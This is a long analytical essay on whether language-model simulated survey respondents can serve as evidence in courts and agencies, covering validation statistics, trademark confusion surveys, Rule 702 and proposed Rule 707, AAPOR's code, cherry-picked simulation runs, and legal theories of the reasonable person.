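Estimating a share of 30 percent to within 5 points, at 95 percent confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 323 people. If a regulator surveys that many people to check a model's answer, it can estimate the share from their responses and doesn't need the model.

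Combining the two sources saves some interviews. With 10,000 simulated answers, the regulator would need about 244 people instead of 323 if the correlation were 0.5, and about 310 if it were 0.2. In the second case, the money saved on 13 interviews might not cover the statistician's fee. *This human study did not involve human subjects* raises the same doubt by asking whether researchers with enough human data to measure a model's bias reliably would be just as happy to use that data alone.

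An agency with many questions, unlike a court with only one, can save more by varying how many people answer each question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that the best number of people for a question is proportional to the square root of the variance left after the correction. If one question leaves four times as much variance as another, it should get twice as many people. They predicted this variance from each question's wording, using a statistical model trained on other questions that people had already answered. Allocating people this way, together with the tuned correction, reduced the average squared error by 11.4 percent for the twins and 10.5 percent for the election survey, about the same as having 11 to 13 percent more human answers. A bad prediction makes the survey less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still answer every question.

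The large savings that make silicon sampling attractive are possible only if most questions are never put to people. An agency with 400 draft notices might test 40 of them on people and rely on the model for the other 360. That is safe only if the model's accuracy on the 40 carries over to the rest.

### Whether accuracy carries over to new questions

Language models' accuracy sometimes carries over to new experiments and questions. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted the effects in unpublished experiments well. In Baltimore, Bafna and colleagues' digital twins ranked new questions by their average answer much better than two statistical methods based on the previous year's survey (a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19). An agency could reasonably use such a ranking to decide which drafts to test on people first.

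The individual estimates were less dependable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins came within 0.10 of the human average on 14 of the 22 questions, but some of their other estimates were much further off. They predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened their windows in the past day, but 37.5 percent had. They also predicted that people walked a few times a week, but the average answer was closer to a few times a month. Checking only the 14 accurate questions would not have revealed these errors, even though all 22 came from the same survey of the same area.

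Ku and colleagues cite a review that lists five obstacles to simulating people and treats generalizing beyond the training data as the most fundamental. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that only one of the 53 studies in that review, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested this by comparing a model with people on scenarios that were new to the model. Memorized answers may therefore have inflated the accuracy reported in the other studies.

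A model that is usually right about individual answers can still give a wrong result if its errors are related to the trait being studied. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a simulation in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate. When researchers used these labels in a regression as if they were human labels, the estimate was off by about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. High accuracy on old questions therefore wouldn't justify using a model to compare, say, how older and younger customers answer a new one.

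A check on one model may not apply to its successor either. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), researchers gave models real people's answers to one questionnaire and had them answer another as those people. The simulated links between questionnaires matched the human ones fairly well in three model families, with correlations of about 0.70 to 0.73. But the newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures. An agency that switched to a newer model would have to repeat its human tests.

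Random selection partly solves this problem. If the agency lists all 400 notices in advance and chooses the 40 for human testing at random, the model's average error on those 40 is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all 400. This holds even if the model has memorized some of the notices, since those are as likely to be chosen as any others. The estimate does not show whether the model is right about a particular notice. A court is in a worse position because the disputes that reach it are not a random sample from any list.

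## What courts and agencies require of survey evidence

A company that wants to use simulated respondents as evidence in an American federal court will usually need an expert to present the results, and the judge must find the expert's method reliable before a jury hears them. Courts have set their standards for consumer surveys mostly in trademark cases, so those cases show what a company would have to prove about a simulated sample. Agencies have more freedom than courts, and they also have a legal reason to find models attractive, because they need government approval to put the same questions to ten or more people.

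### How a trademark survey becomes evidence

A company that sues over a trademark generally has to show that consumers are likely to be confused about who makes the defendant's product. The number of confused consumers must be "appreciable" but needn't be a majority (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023, *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*). Each side can hire an expert to survey consumers and testify about the results.

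Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable principles and methods reliably to the case. The more-likely-than-not standard was added to the rule's text in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules. To judge reliability, courts commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it.

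Survey answers are also out-of-court statements, which the hearsay rule often excludes. One way around this is Rule 703, which lets an expert rely on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material.

Suppose Adidas wants to show that shoppers mistake a Skechers shoe for one of its own. Its expert must question people who are likely to buy the Skechers shoe, so the survey begins with screening questions that exclude everyone else.

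The questions must not suggest an answer. One common format, the Eveready survey, is named after a 1976 case between the maker of Eveready batteries and a company that sold Ever-Ready lamps. Respondents see the defendant's product, without mention of the plaintiff, and say who they think makes it and why. Another format, named after the soft drink Squirt, shows respondents both companies' brands and asks whether they come from the same company. It suits brands that few people could name unprompted, but the question may suggest a connection that respondents would not otherwise have thought of. In either format, neither the respondents nor the interviewers should know who is paying for the survey.

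The expert also needs a control group, because some people will name a famous company whatever they see. The control group sees a similar shoe without the disputed design. The expert subtracts the control group's rate of confusion from the main group's rate to get net confusion, the part the design caused.

A 2020 Supreme Court case shows how much a control can matter. The Court had to decide whether consumers saw Booking.com as a brand or as the generic name of a service. In the company's survey, 74.8 percent of respondents said it was a brand. But Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that 33 percent said the same of Washingmachine.com, which didn't correspond to any company. This suggests that about a third of respondents would have called almost any web address a brand.

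In trademark cases, courts have often treated net confusion of about 15 percent as support for the plaintiff and a figure below 10 percent as support for the defendant, but no fixed percentage decides a case. Judges commonly admit surveys with modest flaws and let the other side attack them at trial.

Human surveys have a mixed reputation in court even when they follow these steps. Beebe and colleagues quote Richard Posner, a former federal appeals judge, on the "tricks of the survey researcher's black arts", and another judge who complained that well-qualified experts reached opposite results. They themselves criticize the standard formats for recording whether people hold a belief but not how strongly. When they added a way for respondents to report their confidence, they found a lot of uncertainty. A shopper who vaguely supposes that Adidas might make the shoe counts the same as one who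 is sure, although only the second is likely to buy the shoe for that reason.

### Putting a simulated sample through the same steps

No reported American decision seems to address whether simulated respondents are admissible as evidence. A court would probably begin with the expert's qualifications. A party might need two experts, because a survey specialist may be unable to explain how a language model produces its answers and a computer scientist may know little about measuring consumer confusion.

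The population is harder to get right. A persona prompt can describe a 35-year-old woman who plans to buy inexpensive sneakers, but the description doesn't make the answer typical of such women. Ratto found that models answering for demographic groups did worse than simply giving every group the overall average. An expert would need evidence that the model represents likely buyers of this kind of shoe, a narrower group than any in Ratto's study.

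The Eveready format creates a further problem because it tests what people can recall about brands. Morris and Leff found that a simulated sample inflated results for well-known brands in particular. If the model names Adidas more often than shoppers would, the error will favor the plaintiff. The model's training data may also include text about the lawsuit or the two shoes. The expert would have to give the model a picture of the shoe rather than a description, because mentioning three stripes or a green heel would point out features that shoppers might not notice.

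A control group would remove some of these errors but not all of them. In this invented example, the expert divides 400 shoppers equally between the two shoes and runs two simulations of the same survey:

| | Name Adidas on seeing the disputed shoe | Name Adidas on seeing the control shoe | Net confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 shoppers | 21% | 13% | 8 points |
| Simulation A | 46% | 38% | 8 points |
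| Simulation B | 21% | 3% | 18 points |

Respondents in Simulation A name Adidas far too often, but the excess is the same for both shoes, so subtracting the control rate still gives the correct net confusion. Simulation B matches the real shoppers exactly on the disputed shoe but more than doubles net confusion, because its respondents rarely guess Adidas when they see the control. Real shoppers guess, lose interest and name the first sports brand they think of. A model whose answers vary little may produce far fewer such responses, leaving little to subtract from the rate for the disputed shoe.

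Net confusion is a treatment effect, which might seem to favor simulation, since models often get the direction of an effect right. But direction settles little in a trademark case. A design that resembles a famous one will usually cause at least some confusion, and the parties argue over how much. In Arbel's negligence study, the models' reaction to how common a precaution was came out nearly twice as large as people's. An error of that size would turn net confusion of 8 percent, which helps the defendant, into 16 percent, which helps the plaintiff. (The human survey isn't precise either. Its margin of error is about 7 points.)

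Rule 702 also requires sufficient facts or data, so the expert would need evidence that the simulated answers match those of real shoppers. Most validation studies concern opinion polls, elections, experiments and product ratings. A more convincing study would run the questions from several dozen unpublished trademark surveys on the model and report how often the model's confusion rate and the survey's fell on the same side of 10 or 15 percent. It would need to include surveys that found little confusion, because otherwise a model that always found confusion would look accurate.

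One advantage of a simulation over a human survey as evidence is that the opposing expert can repeat it in an afternoon with the same prompts, or change one word and see how the answers differ, as long as the model remains available. A human survey can't be repeated this way with the same respondents, because they have already seen the product.

The expert could instead survey some real shoppers and use their answers to correct the simulated ones. That would meet many of these objections, but the result would then depend mostly on the human answers.

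### The polling profession's rules

A court applying Rule 703, or judging reliability more generally, may want to know whether survey researchers rely on simulated answers. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, addressed the question twice in 2026.

In May it published *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by a task force with members from universities, polling organizations, technology companies and the US Census Bureau. The report ranks the uses of AI in surveys by risk and lists simulating answers as the riskiest of the core tasks it considers. The task force accepts simulated answers for pretesting, pilot work and exploration, as long as researchers label them clearly. For example, a researcher might run a questionnaire on a model to find a question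 that sends people to the wrong follow-up. The task force is much more skeptical of vendors who sell whole "samples" of simulated people, and it avoids the word "sample" because the method doesn't sample anyone.

If researchers replace people with a language model, the task force thinks the study should ideally include some human respondents for comparison. It also recommends checking whether results change with the prompt or the model, and repeating fixed test questions over time, because companies update their models without notice. It warns that a model that did well on one task may not do well on another.

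Some of the task force's members work for organizations that depend on human surveys, including Gallup and Pew, but others work for Microsoft and Meta, which develop language models. The task force's conclusions are also consistent with evidence gathered by people who have no stake in either business.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which AAPOR's members amended in June, now defines respondents and participants as human beings and states that generated answers, including digital twins, are not participants. Researchers must identify any such answers in a study of public opinion. The words "poll" and "survey" imply human respondents, so members should not use them for data created with AI.

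The code also requires researchers who release results to the public or to a client to disclose the number of human responses, whether the sample was AI-generated or mixed, and how they generated any artificial answers. They must report the exact questions and any instructions to chatbots. They must also explain which tasks AI performed and at which steps a person checked its output, or say that they don't know.

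The AAPOR code doesn't bind courts, experts needn't belong to AAPOR, and the code doesn't ban simulated answers. But an expert who told a jury about "a survey of 10,000 consumers" when no consumer had answered would contradict the code, and opposing counsel could quote its definition. The code also makes it harder to argue that survey researchers would reasonably rely on simulated answers in place of human ones, at least until better validation studies exist.

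### Reporting only the favorable run

A party that pays for a human survey usually gets one result, or perhaps two if it runs a pilot, because a second full survey costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At the price Lam and colleagues paid, a hundred simulated samples of 400 respondents each would cost about $200. An expert could use a different model, persona prompt, question order or temperature for each sample, and every choice might be defensible on its own.

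Suppose that true net confusion is 8 percent, and that reasonable versions of a simulation give results that are right on average but vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the results are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of *k* results will on average be

best result = 8 + *c<sub>k</sub>* × 6

where *c<sub>k</sub>* is about 1.9 for 20 attempts and 2.5 for 100. A party that tries 20 versions can expect its best one to show about 19 percent confusion, and with 100 versions it can expect about 23 percent. The defendant can search in the other direction and report that nobody is confused at all. Each expert could then truthfully describe the method behind the reported number, and the judge would see two careful simulations that disagree.

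Disclosure rules leave room for this. In federal civil cases, a testifying expert must give the other side a report containing the facts or data considered in forming the opinion. But a party can hire a consulting expert who never testifies, and the other side usually cannot obtain that person's work. The consultant could run all hundred versions and pass on only the settings of the best one to the testifying expert, who would run it once and might never learn about the other 99.

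AAPOR's code partly addresses this. It forbids members from knowingly selecting methods that yield misleading conclusions, and its disclosure rules would require an expert to reveal the prompt and how the answers were generated. But the rules don't expressly require researchers to disclose runs they discarded. A judge could admit the evidence only if the party offering it disclosed every run, including a consultant's. AI companies' records of a customer's requests might help the other side check that no runs are missing.

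Full disclosure would show that the 19 percent came from the top of a range centered on 8, but it wouldn't expose an error that all the versions share, such as too few answers naming Adidas for the control shoe.

Preregistration is a stronger safeguard in most research. The researcher files the questions, sample size and analysis in a public registry before collecting any answers, and can't quietly change them afterward. This works with human respondents because nobody knows the results in advance, but an expert using a model can run the simulation privately, find the version that gives the desired answer, and then register that version. Registration would show only that the expert hadn't changed the plan after filing it.

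Courts could close that gap by taking the choice away from the party that benefits. The two sides could agree on a list of models and wordings before running any of them, then report the results for every combination. If they can't agree, the judge could appoint a neutral expert, as the federal rules already allow. The party could also register the model's predictions before questioning real people, as Bafna and colleagues did in Baltimore. Private trial runs would then be much less useful to the party, because it couldn't know which version the human answers would support.

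### Simulating a survey before paying for one

In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation* (April 2026), Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri, consultants at the economic consulting firm Brattle Group, propose a more modest use. They suggest that lawyers and experts use simulated surveys to prepare a case, but not as evidence. Brattle sells expert services, including litigation surveys, so it would benefit both from a cheap planning tool and from a rule that the final evidence must still come from people. Giri also coauthored the article on Lanham Act surveys that described the Adidas dispute.

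Lawyers often have to decide early in a case whether to pay for a survey. A small pilot study can help, but pilots cost money too, and testing several theories may require several pilots. Weemaes and colleagues think a simulation could partly replace them. It might reveal unclear or leading questions, results that depend heavily on how the survey is arranged, or product features that deserve attention in a patent case. They also imagine market research firms offering panels of simulated consumers that clients could try before buying a real survey.

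A mistake at this stage does less harm than one at trial, because a later human survey could correct it. But if a simulation wrongly suggests that nobody is confused, the plaintiff may drop a good claim or settle it cheaply before any human survey is done.

Their weakest suggestion is to simulate people from small, scattered or hard-to-reach populations to see whether meaningful differences between them are likely, and to save real respondents for the final survey. Rothschild and colleagues expect simulated answers to be less accurate for the groups that are expensive to survey. Ratto's results also suggest lower accuracy for several disadvantaged groups, and differences between people are among the things that simulations reproduce worst.

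Checking question wording is a safer use, because an expert can read the question and judge whether the model has found a real fault. But a party could also use the model to slant a survey, by trying fifty wordings on it and putting the one that produced the most confusion to real shoppers. The final survey would have real respondents and a proper control group, but a biased question. Helm and Priebe's results suggest that some differences in wording that affect the model would not affect people, which would make the model less useful both for slanting a survey and for checking one.

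People often give survey answers that make them look good. Weemaes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model trained on such answers reduces this distortion, repeats it or makes it worse. They plan to train models on two surveys that differ only in whether the wording discourages such answers, and then compare the simulated results.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on a model. Its application is less clear when a party offers AI output without an expert. For example, a paralegal who can't explain how the system works could in principle simulate a thousand shoppers, print the percentage who named Adidas and testify only that the printout is genuine.

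The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied AI evidence since 2023 and published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The proposal wouldn't cover judges who consult a chatbot themselves, as Judge Newsom did, because no party offers the chatbot's answer as evidence.

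The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with revisions, and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some wanted to require an expert in every case.

They also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer no rule, and that it was still hypothetical that parties would offer AI conclusions without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's summary of the debate, reports that the department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant. One person's submission in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule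 and Testimony Packet* (2026) described a search of case law that found no attempt, as of January 2026, to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert.

Federal public defenders disagreed. Nicole Owens, who leads the defenders' office in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI evidence from prosecutors in their cases. Her example was software that copies a phone's contents and also infers relationships from them. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that a judge could currently admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without any reliability test.

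At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the committee chose a preferred new draft but decided not to publish it yet. The draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, the party could use other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The committee's report for the June meeting of its parent body, the Standing Committee, recommended no action on the rule.

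The draft's explanatory note is useful whatever happens to the rule, because it lists what judges should examine. Several items bear directly on simulated respondents:

| What the judge should consider | Difficulty for a simulated sample |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represents the population in the case | Developers rarely publish the data, and post-training can change the answers again |
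| Whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances | Most tests concern polls and experiments rather than legal disputes |
| Whether others can reproduce or audit the output | Companies update and retire models |
| Whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access | Outsiders can usually query a commercial model but not inspect it |

The note advises judges to exclude a system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although validation studies can overcome this objection. Validation may be the most realistic route for simulated respondents, because researchers can measure how often their answers match people's even though nobody can trace why a model gave a particular persona's answer. The note also suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, since they won't see the machine cross-examined.

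The committee planned to discuss the draft with technical experts and litigators in the autumn, on October 15, 2026, according to LexVisio. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants' interests, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the event was partly meant to decide whether a rule is necessary at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

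The delay matters less for simulated surveys than for most AI evidence, because a party with a serious trademark claim would almost certainly call an expert to present such a survey. Rule 702 already governs expert testimony, so it would apply without any new rule.

### Regulators and the reasonable consumer

Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to their choices. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the advertiser is responsible for the false one. In a 1973 case about Firestone's "safe tire" advertisements, a federal appeals court wrote that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled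 15 or even 10 percent of buyers.

The Commission can often decide what an advertisement claims from the advertisement alone. It is more likely to need a survey when a claim is implied and people might disagree about whether the advertisement makes it. The tendency of model answers to bunch together is especially harmful in those cases, because it could hide the 15 percent of people who are misled and lead the Commission to drop a case it could have won. A model can also favor a reading that few people share, as GPT-4 did with the bathtub full of paint.

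The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more people identical questions, even if answering is voluntary. For a new survey, the agency normally invites public comment for 60 days, then submits its plan and allows another 30 days for comments. Asking nine people requires no approval, but a sample that small can easily miss a problem. If 15 percent of the public would misread a notice, the chance that none of the nine would misread it is 0.85<sup>9</sup>, or about 23 percent.

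The Act exempts information that an agency collects in an investigation or case against a particular company, so the Commission can survey consumers about a suspect advertisement without the usual approval. Agencies can also get advance approval for a category of similar small studies, such as tests of how well people understand a form, and then get each one cleared much faster.

The Act covers questions put to people and organizations, so it appears not to apply to simulated respondents. This makes them attractive for pilot-testing disclosures before the public sees them, one of the uses Arbel proposes. An agency could write ten versions of a fee notice, ask simulated consumers what they would pay under each, and have results the same day.

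Choosing between drafts requires knowing only the direction of a treatment effect, and the evidence for models is strongest on direction. But ten careful drafts of one notice may differ very little in how well people understand them, and models often produce an effect where people show none. Unlike an opinion poll, a test of understanding also depends on what people skip. Models process every word of the fine print, and prompting one to answer as a tired customer who left school at sixteen doesn't reliably reproduce what that customer would skip. Simulations are therefore more likely to detect contradictions in a notice than to detect that people won't finish reading it.

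With advance approval, an agency could then test the two or three most promising drafts on people. If it skipped that step, it would also lose the Act's outside checks. The public can criticize a government survey's questions before the survey begins, but an agency could run a simulation without anyone outside it knowing.

That would change if the agency used the results to justify a binding rule. Federal agencies generally have to publish the important studies behind a proposed rule so that people can comment on them, and courts can strike down a rule that lacks a reasoned explanation. An agency relying on simulated consumers would therefore have to publish its models, prompts and results, and respond to companies that had run the same notice through a different model and got different results. The federal evidence rules don't strictly apply in the Commission's own hearings, but its procedures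 also exclude unreliable evidence.

No U.S. or foreign regulator seems to have said publicly that it based a disclosure requirement on simulated respondents. The task force's report is the closest thing to official American guidance, but it represents only the views of the people who wrote it, even though one task force member works for the Census Bureau.

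## Whether simulated opinion should count in judging what is reasonable

In *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, Judge Wood refused to hear how other viewers had understood the commercial, because she thought their reactions had no bearing on what was reasonable. Even a perfect simulation of the audience would not have helped Leonard. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, wants to know how consumers understand an advertisement. Anyone who brings simulated opinion to a court therefore has to show that it matches real opinion, which surveys can test. They also have to show that real opinion matters to the legal question, and how much weight it deserves is a dispute about law.

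### What people do and what they ought to do

Lawyers usually trace the reasonable person to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case about a haystack that caught fire and burned a neighbor's cottages. The court compared the haystack's owner with "a man of ordinary prudence". On the empirical view of reasonableness, reasonable conduct is just what ordinary people do or accept. *The Nature of Reasonableness*, by Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, names several scholars who still hold some version of this view, including Mark Geistfeld, who argues that jurors' own understanding of the duty of care largely determines what the duty is.

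Simulated respondents might show what people accept, but they are a poor source of evidence about what people do. In the 2021 negligence experiments, Jaeger told participants that 10 or 90 percent of companies would have bought the safer trucks. In a real lawsuit, the parties would dispute that figure. Simulated truck owners could only guess at it, so the parties would need sales records or industry testimony to settle it.

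The UK Supreme Court rejected the empirical view in *Healthcare at Home v. Common Services Agency* (2014). English judges have long described the reasonable man as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, an ordinary London bus. The court wrote that it would be "misconceived" for a party to call actual passengers to testify about how they would have acted, because reasonableness is a legal standard for the court to apply. On this normative view, reasonable conduct is what people ought to do. The legal scholars Alan Miller and Ronen Perry go further and call an empirical definition "a logical impossibility".

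Normative theorists disagree about what people ought to do. As Jaeger explains in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, economic theorists rely on the Hand formula, while theorists influenced by Immanuel Kant hold that nobody may impose a significant risk on others without their consent. On the strictest Kantian view, this holds however expensive the risk would be to avoid. No poll can decide between these theories, but Arbel suggests that simulated respondents could show whether people would understand a proposed standard, since a rule can't guide conduct if most people miss the distinction it depends on.

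Accurate opinion data can reflect hindsight bias, which courts are supposed to exclude. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged a therapist's assessment of how dangerous a patient was. Of those who read that the patient later became violent, 24 percent found the therapist negligent, compared with 6 percent of those who read that no violence followed. A simulation that reproduced this gap would be accurate, but a court should judge the therapist by what a careful therapist could have known at the time. The court would do better to ask people, real or simulated, without revealing the outcome. A trial can't hide the outcome from jurors, because they know why the plaintiff is suing.

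A shipping case shows how common practice and moral judgment can both count. In March 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges that two tugs were towing from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Weather reports had persuaded the masters of four other tows to take shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working radio, and only one company on the coast supplied radios to its tugs. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment (reprinted in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*, a handout for an economics course).

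Lawyers often cite *The T.J. Hooper* for the normative view of reasonableness, because it allows courts to condemn something that everyone does. Judge Learned Hand didn't need to go that far, since some tugs carried radios and the trade had no settled custom. Tobia defends a mixed view, in which reasonableness is partly statistical and partly prescriptive. On that view, simulated opinion is one input among others. Nobody has established how much weight each part should get, so a judge who learned that 60 percent of people would accept some conduct still wouldn't know how to rule.

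Most American law professors also seem to hold a mixed view. Tobia and colleagues report a survey of more than 600 of them, in which 84 percent accepted or leaned toward considering custom when judging what is reasonable, 70 percent what is good or fair, and 40 percent what is efficient. More than half favored both custom and fairness.

### How ordinary people picture the reasonable person

In a 2018 experiment, Tobia found that Americans place the reasonable amount of something between the average and the ideal. Tobia and colleagues repeated it with 2,351 people in ten countries, who estimated 33 quantities. In nine countries, the median reasonable amount fell between the median average and median ideal amounts, or equaled one of them, for at least 85 percent of the questions. In India it did so for only 30 percent. By a stricter test that excludes ties, the share was still above half in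 every country except India and Lithuania.

| Median answer | Average | Legally reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of notice from a landlord, Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| Hours of notice from a landlord, United States | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighborhood, Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighborhood, United States | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial, Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 |
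| Weeks before a criminal trial, Lithuania | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The researchers recruited people differently in each country, so these figures don't establish national differences. But they do show that a court can't get an amount from the shared pattern alone. A model could learn that a reasonable amount lies between the usual amount and a good one, and still give a German court the amount Americans consider reasonable.

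In many negligence and self-defense cases, jurors have to imagine a reasonable person rather than a reasonable amount. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg studied how people do this in *How to make a reasonable person*. They wrote eleven cases and listed fifteen facts about each defendant, five about demographics, five about character or tastes, and five about actions. In one case, Nadia shoots her husband, who has been jailed for abusing her, while he is attacking her. One group of participants chose the facts that would also be true of a reasonable person in the defendant's situation, and another chose those that would not.

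People kept 59 percent of the facts and changed only 6 percent, and nearly all the changes were to actions. In Nadia's case, the most common change was to say that a reasonable person would have sought help after an earlier emergency room visit. People tended to keep facts that a separate group had rated as normal, and to change those that were abnormal and under the defendant's control.

So people seem to start from the defendant and correct the behavior, rather than start from an average citizen. Researchers can use a varied set of personas to simulate the jurors who judge Nadia, as in Arbel's experiments, but to simulate the reasonable person they would have to give the model some of Nadia's own traits. American law generally takes age and physical disability into account, but not race or ethnicity. A prompt that listed everything about Nadia could therefore include a trait that jurors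 are supposed to ignore.

Wu and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with jurors who imagined a more specific figure, such as a reasonable woman. Ratings for standards based on demographic traits averaged 55, but many were close to 0 or 100. Simulated answers that all clustered around 55 would match the average but not show this disagreement.

Cost also affects people's judgments more than the 2021 experiments suggested. In five later experiments with 1,046 participants, Jaeger stated the cost of the precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the harm in every case. People judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost. They also became harsher as the probability of harm rose, by more than the Hand formula can explain, even when Jaeger gave them a recommendation based on cost-benefit analysis. Arbel's models, which react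 strongly to cost, may therefore exaggerate a real tendency in people's judgments. But the difference between the two sets of experiments also suggests that lay people's standard depends on how a case is described, which makes it harder to say what a model should match.

### The model as a dictionary

Arbel proposes that judges use simulated respondents much as they use dictionaries, as a reference that informs a ruling without dictating it. Arbel argues that when a judge rules that "no reasonable person" could take an advertisement seriously, the ruling sounds like a report about the public, but the judge usually has no data and may really be making a policy choice. Readers can't tell which, because they have nothing to compare the ruling with. If a cheap estimate of lay opinion existed, a judge could still depart from it but would have to say why.

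Arbel gives the example of a court that rules that no reasonable person would have found a police search coercive, although simulated members of the community do find it coercive. The court could keep its ruling but should then admit that the ruling rests on a value judgment. Simulation is therefore useful even under the normative view. Arbel expects it to be most useful, and least controversial, where the law explicitly depends on what people think, as in cases on misleading advertisements.

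The argument works only if the estimate is right. When Patel and colleagues asked how long the government may reasonably detain an immigrant before removal, the typical person said 10 days, while the typical model answer was 90. Measured against the model's answer, a judge who shared the ordinary view would have appeared to depart from it. Actual departures from lay opinion would be harder to see than they are now, because they would appear to have the public's support.

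A small change in a prompt can change a model's answer, whereas two judges who open the same edition of a dictionary find the same definition. Arbel proposes that courts disclose the model, the prompt and the personas so that the parties can try alternatives. That would help if judges also disclosed the simulations that contradicted their conclusions. Citing a model does not make a judge's reasoning more transparent if the judge consults it in private and cites it only when the results support the ruling.

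### How well judges know public opinion

Arbel's strongest point is that the realistic alternative to a simulation is often a judge's guess. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) tested such guesses with two insurance disputes. In one, workers became ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the claim depended on whether the sand was "pollution". In the other, blasting at a ski lodge damaged a nearby house, and the claim depended on whether that was "earth movement". The study varied whether the disputed word would defeat or establish the claim, so sympathy for one side couldn't explain the results.

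Lay people disagreed about both words and, whichever reading they chose, overestimated how many others shared it, as did judges. This can decide a case. Courts normally read an unclear insurance policy in the customer's favor, but a judge who wrongly believes that everyone shares their reading won't see that the policy is unclear. Being careful may not help much. Solan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had been told about false consensus bias showed about as much of it as people who had not.

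A simulated sample can overstate agreement just as a judge can, because a model may give the same reading in every session. A better check on a judge is to ask the model to estimate what share of the public holds each reading. Martínez's comparison of GPT-4 with courts is encouraging, because the model tracked the lay majority at least as reliably as courts did. However, the comparison tested whether the model could identify the most common reading, while false consensus is an error about how many people share a reading. Researchers could test for that error by asking judges and a model to estimate the shares before surveying the public. If a judge estimated that 90 percent of people held a reading, the model estimated 75 percent and the survey found 60 percent, the model would be off by 15 points, half the judge's error.

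More accurate estimates of public opinion would make no difference if judges were unwilling to consider them. *The Empirical Double Standard* (Levine and Chao, 2026) compares how American courts treat opinion surveys in different fields. Courts regularly admit surveys in trademark, false advertising, patent and antitrust cases, often despite flaws. They usually exclude or ignore them in cases about obscenity, the death penalty and police searches, even though the law in those areas also refers to the community's views. An obscenity case, for example, depends partly on contemporary community standards.

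Levine and Chao think that judges have strong moral intuitions about criminal cases, so they feel less need to hear from others. That is an inference from published opinions, and the civil and criminal cases came from different kinds of courts. Still, these criminal cases are a problem for Arbel's account, in which judges guess because data is scarce, since defendants offered surveys of real people and judges rejected them. Judges are unlikely to be more receptive to simulated respondents, which are cheaper but less reliable. Justice Neil Gorsuch did acknowledge in a 2018 dissent that judges are "hardly the representative group you'd expect (or want)" to make empirical judgments for the whole country.

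### Asking people instead of predicting them

Arbel presents better information about lay opinion as a way to make the law more democratic. But people can reasonably want to be asked, even if someone could predict their answers correctly. A person who is asked can object to the question or think again before answering, and a prediction made from age and party allows neither. Ordinary surveys also leave most people out, and a judge working alone asks nobody. This objection therefore has little force against a judge who uses a model to check an intuition, but much more against an agency that simulates the public instead of consulting it, because real people then lose a say they would have had.

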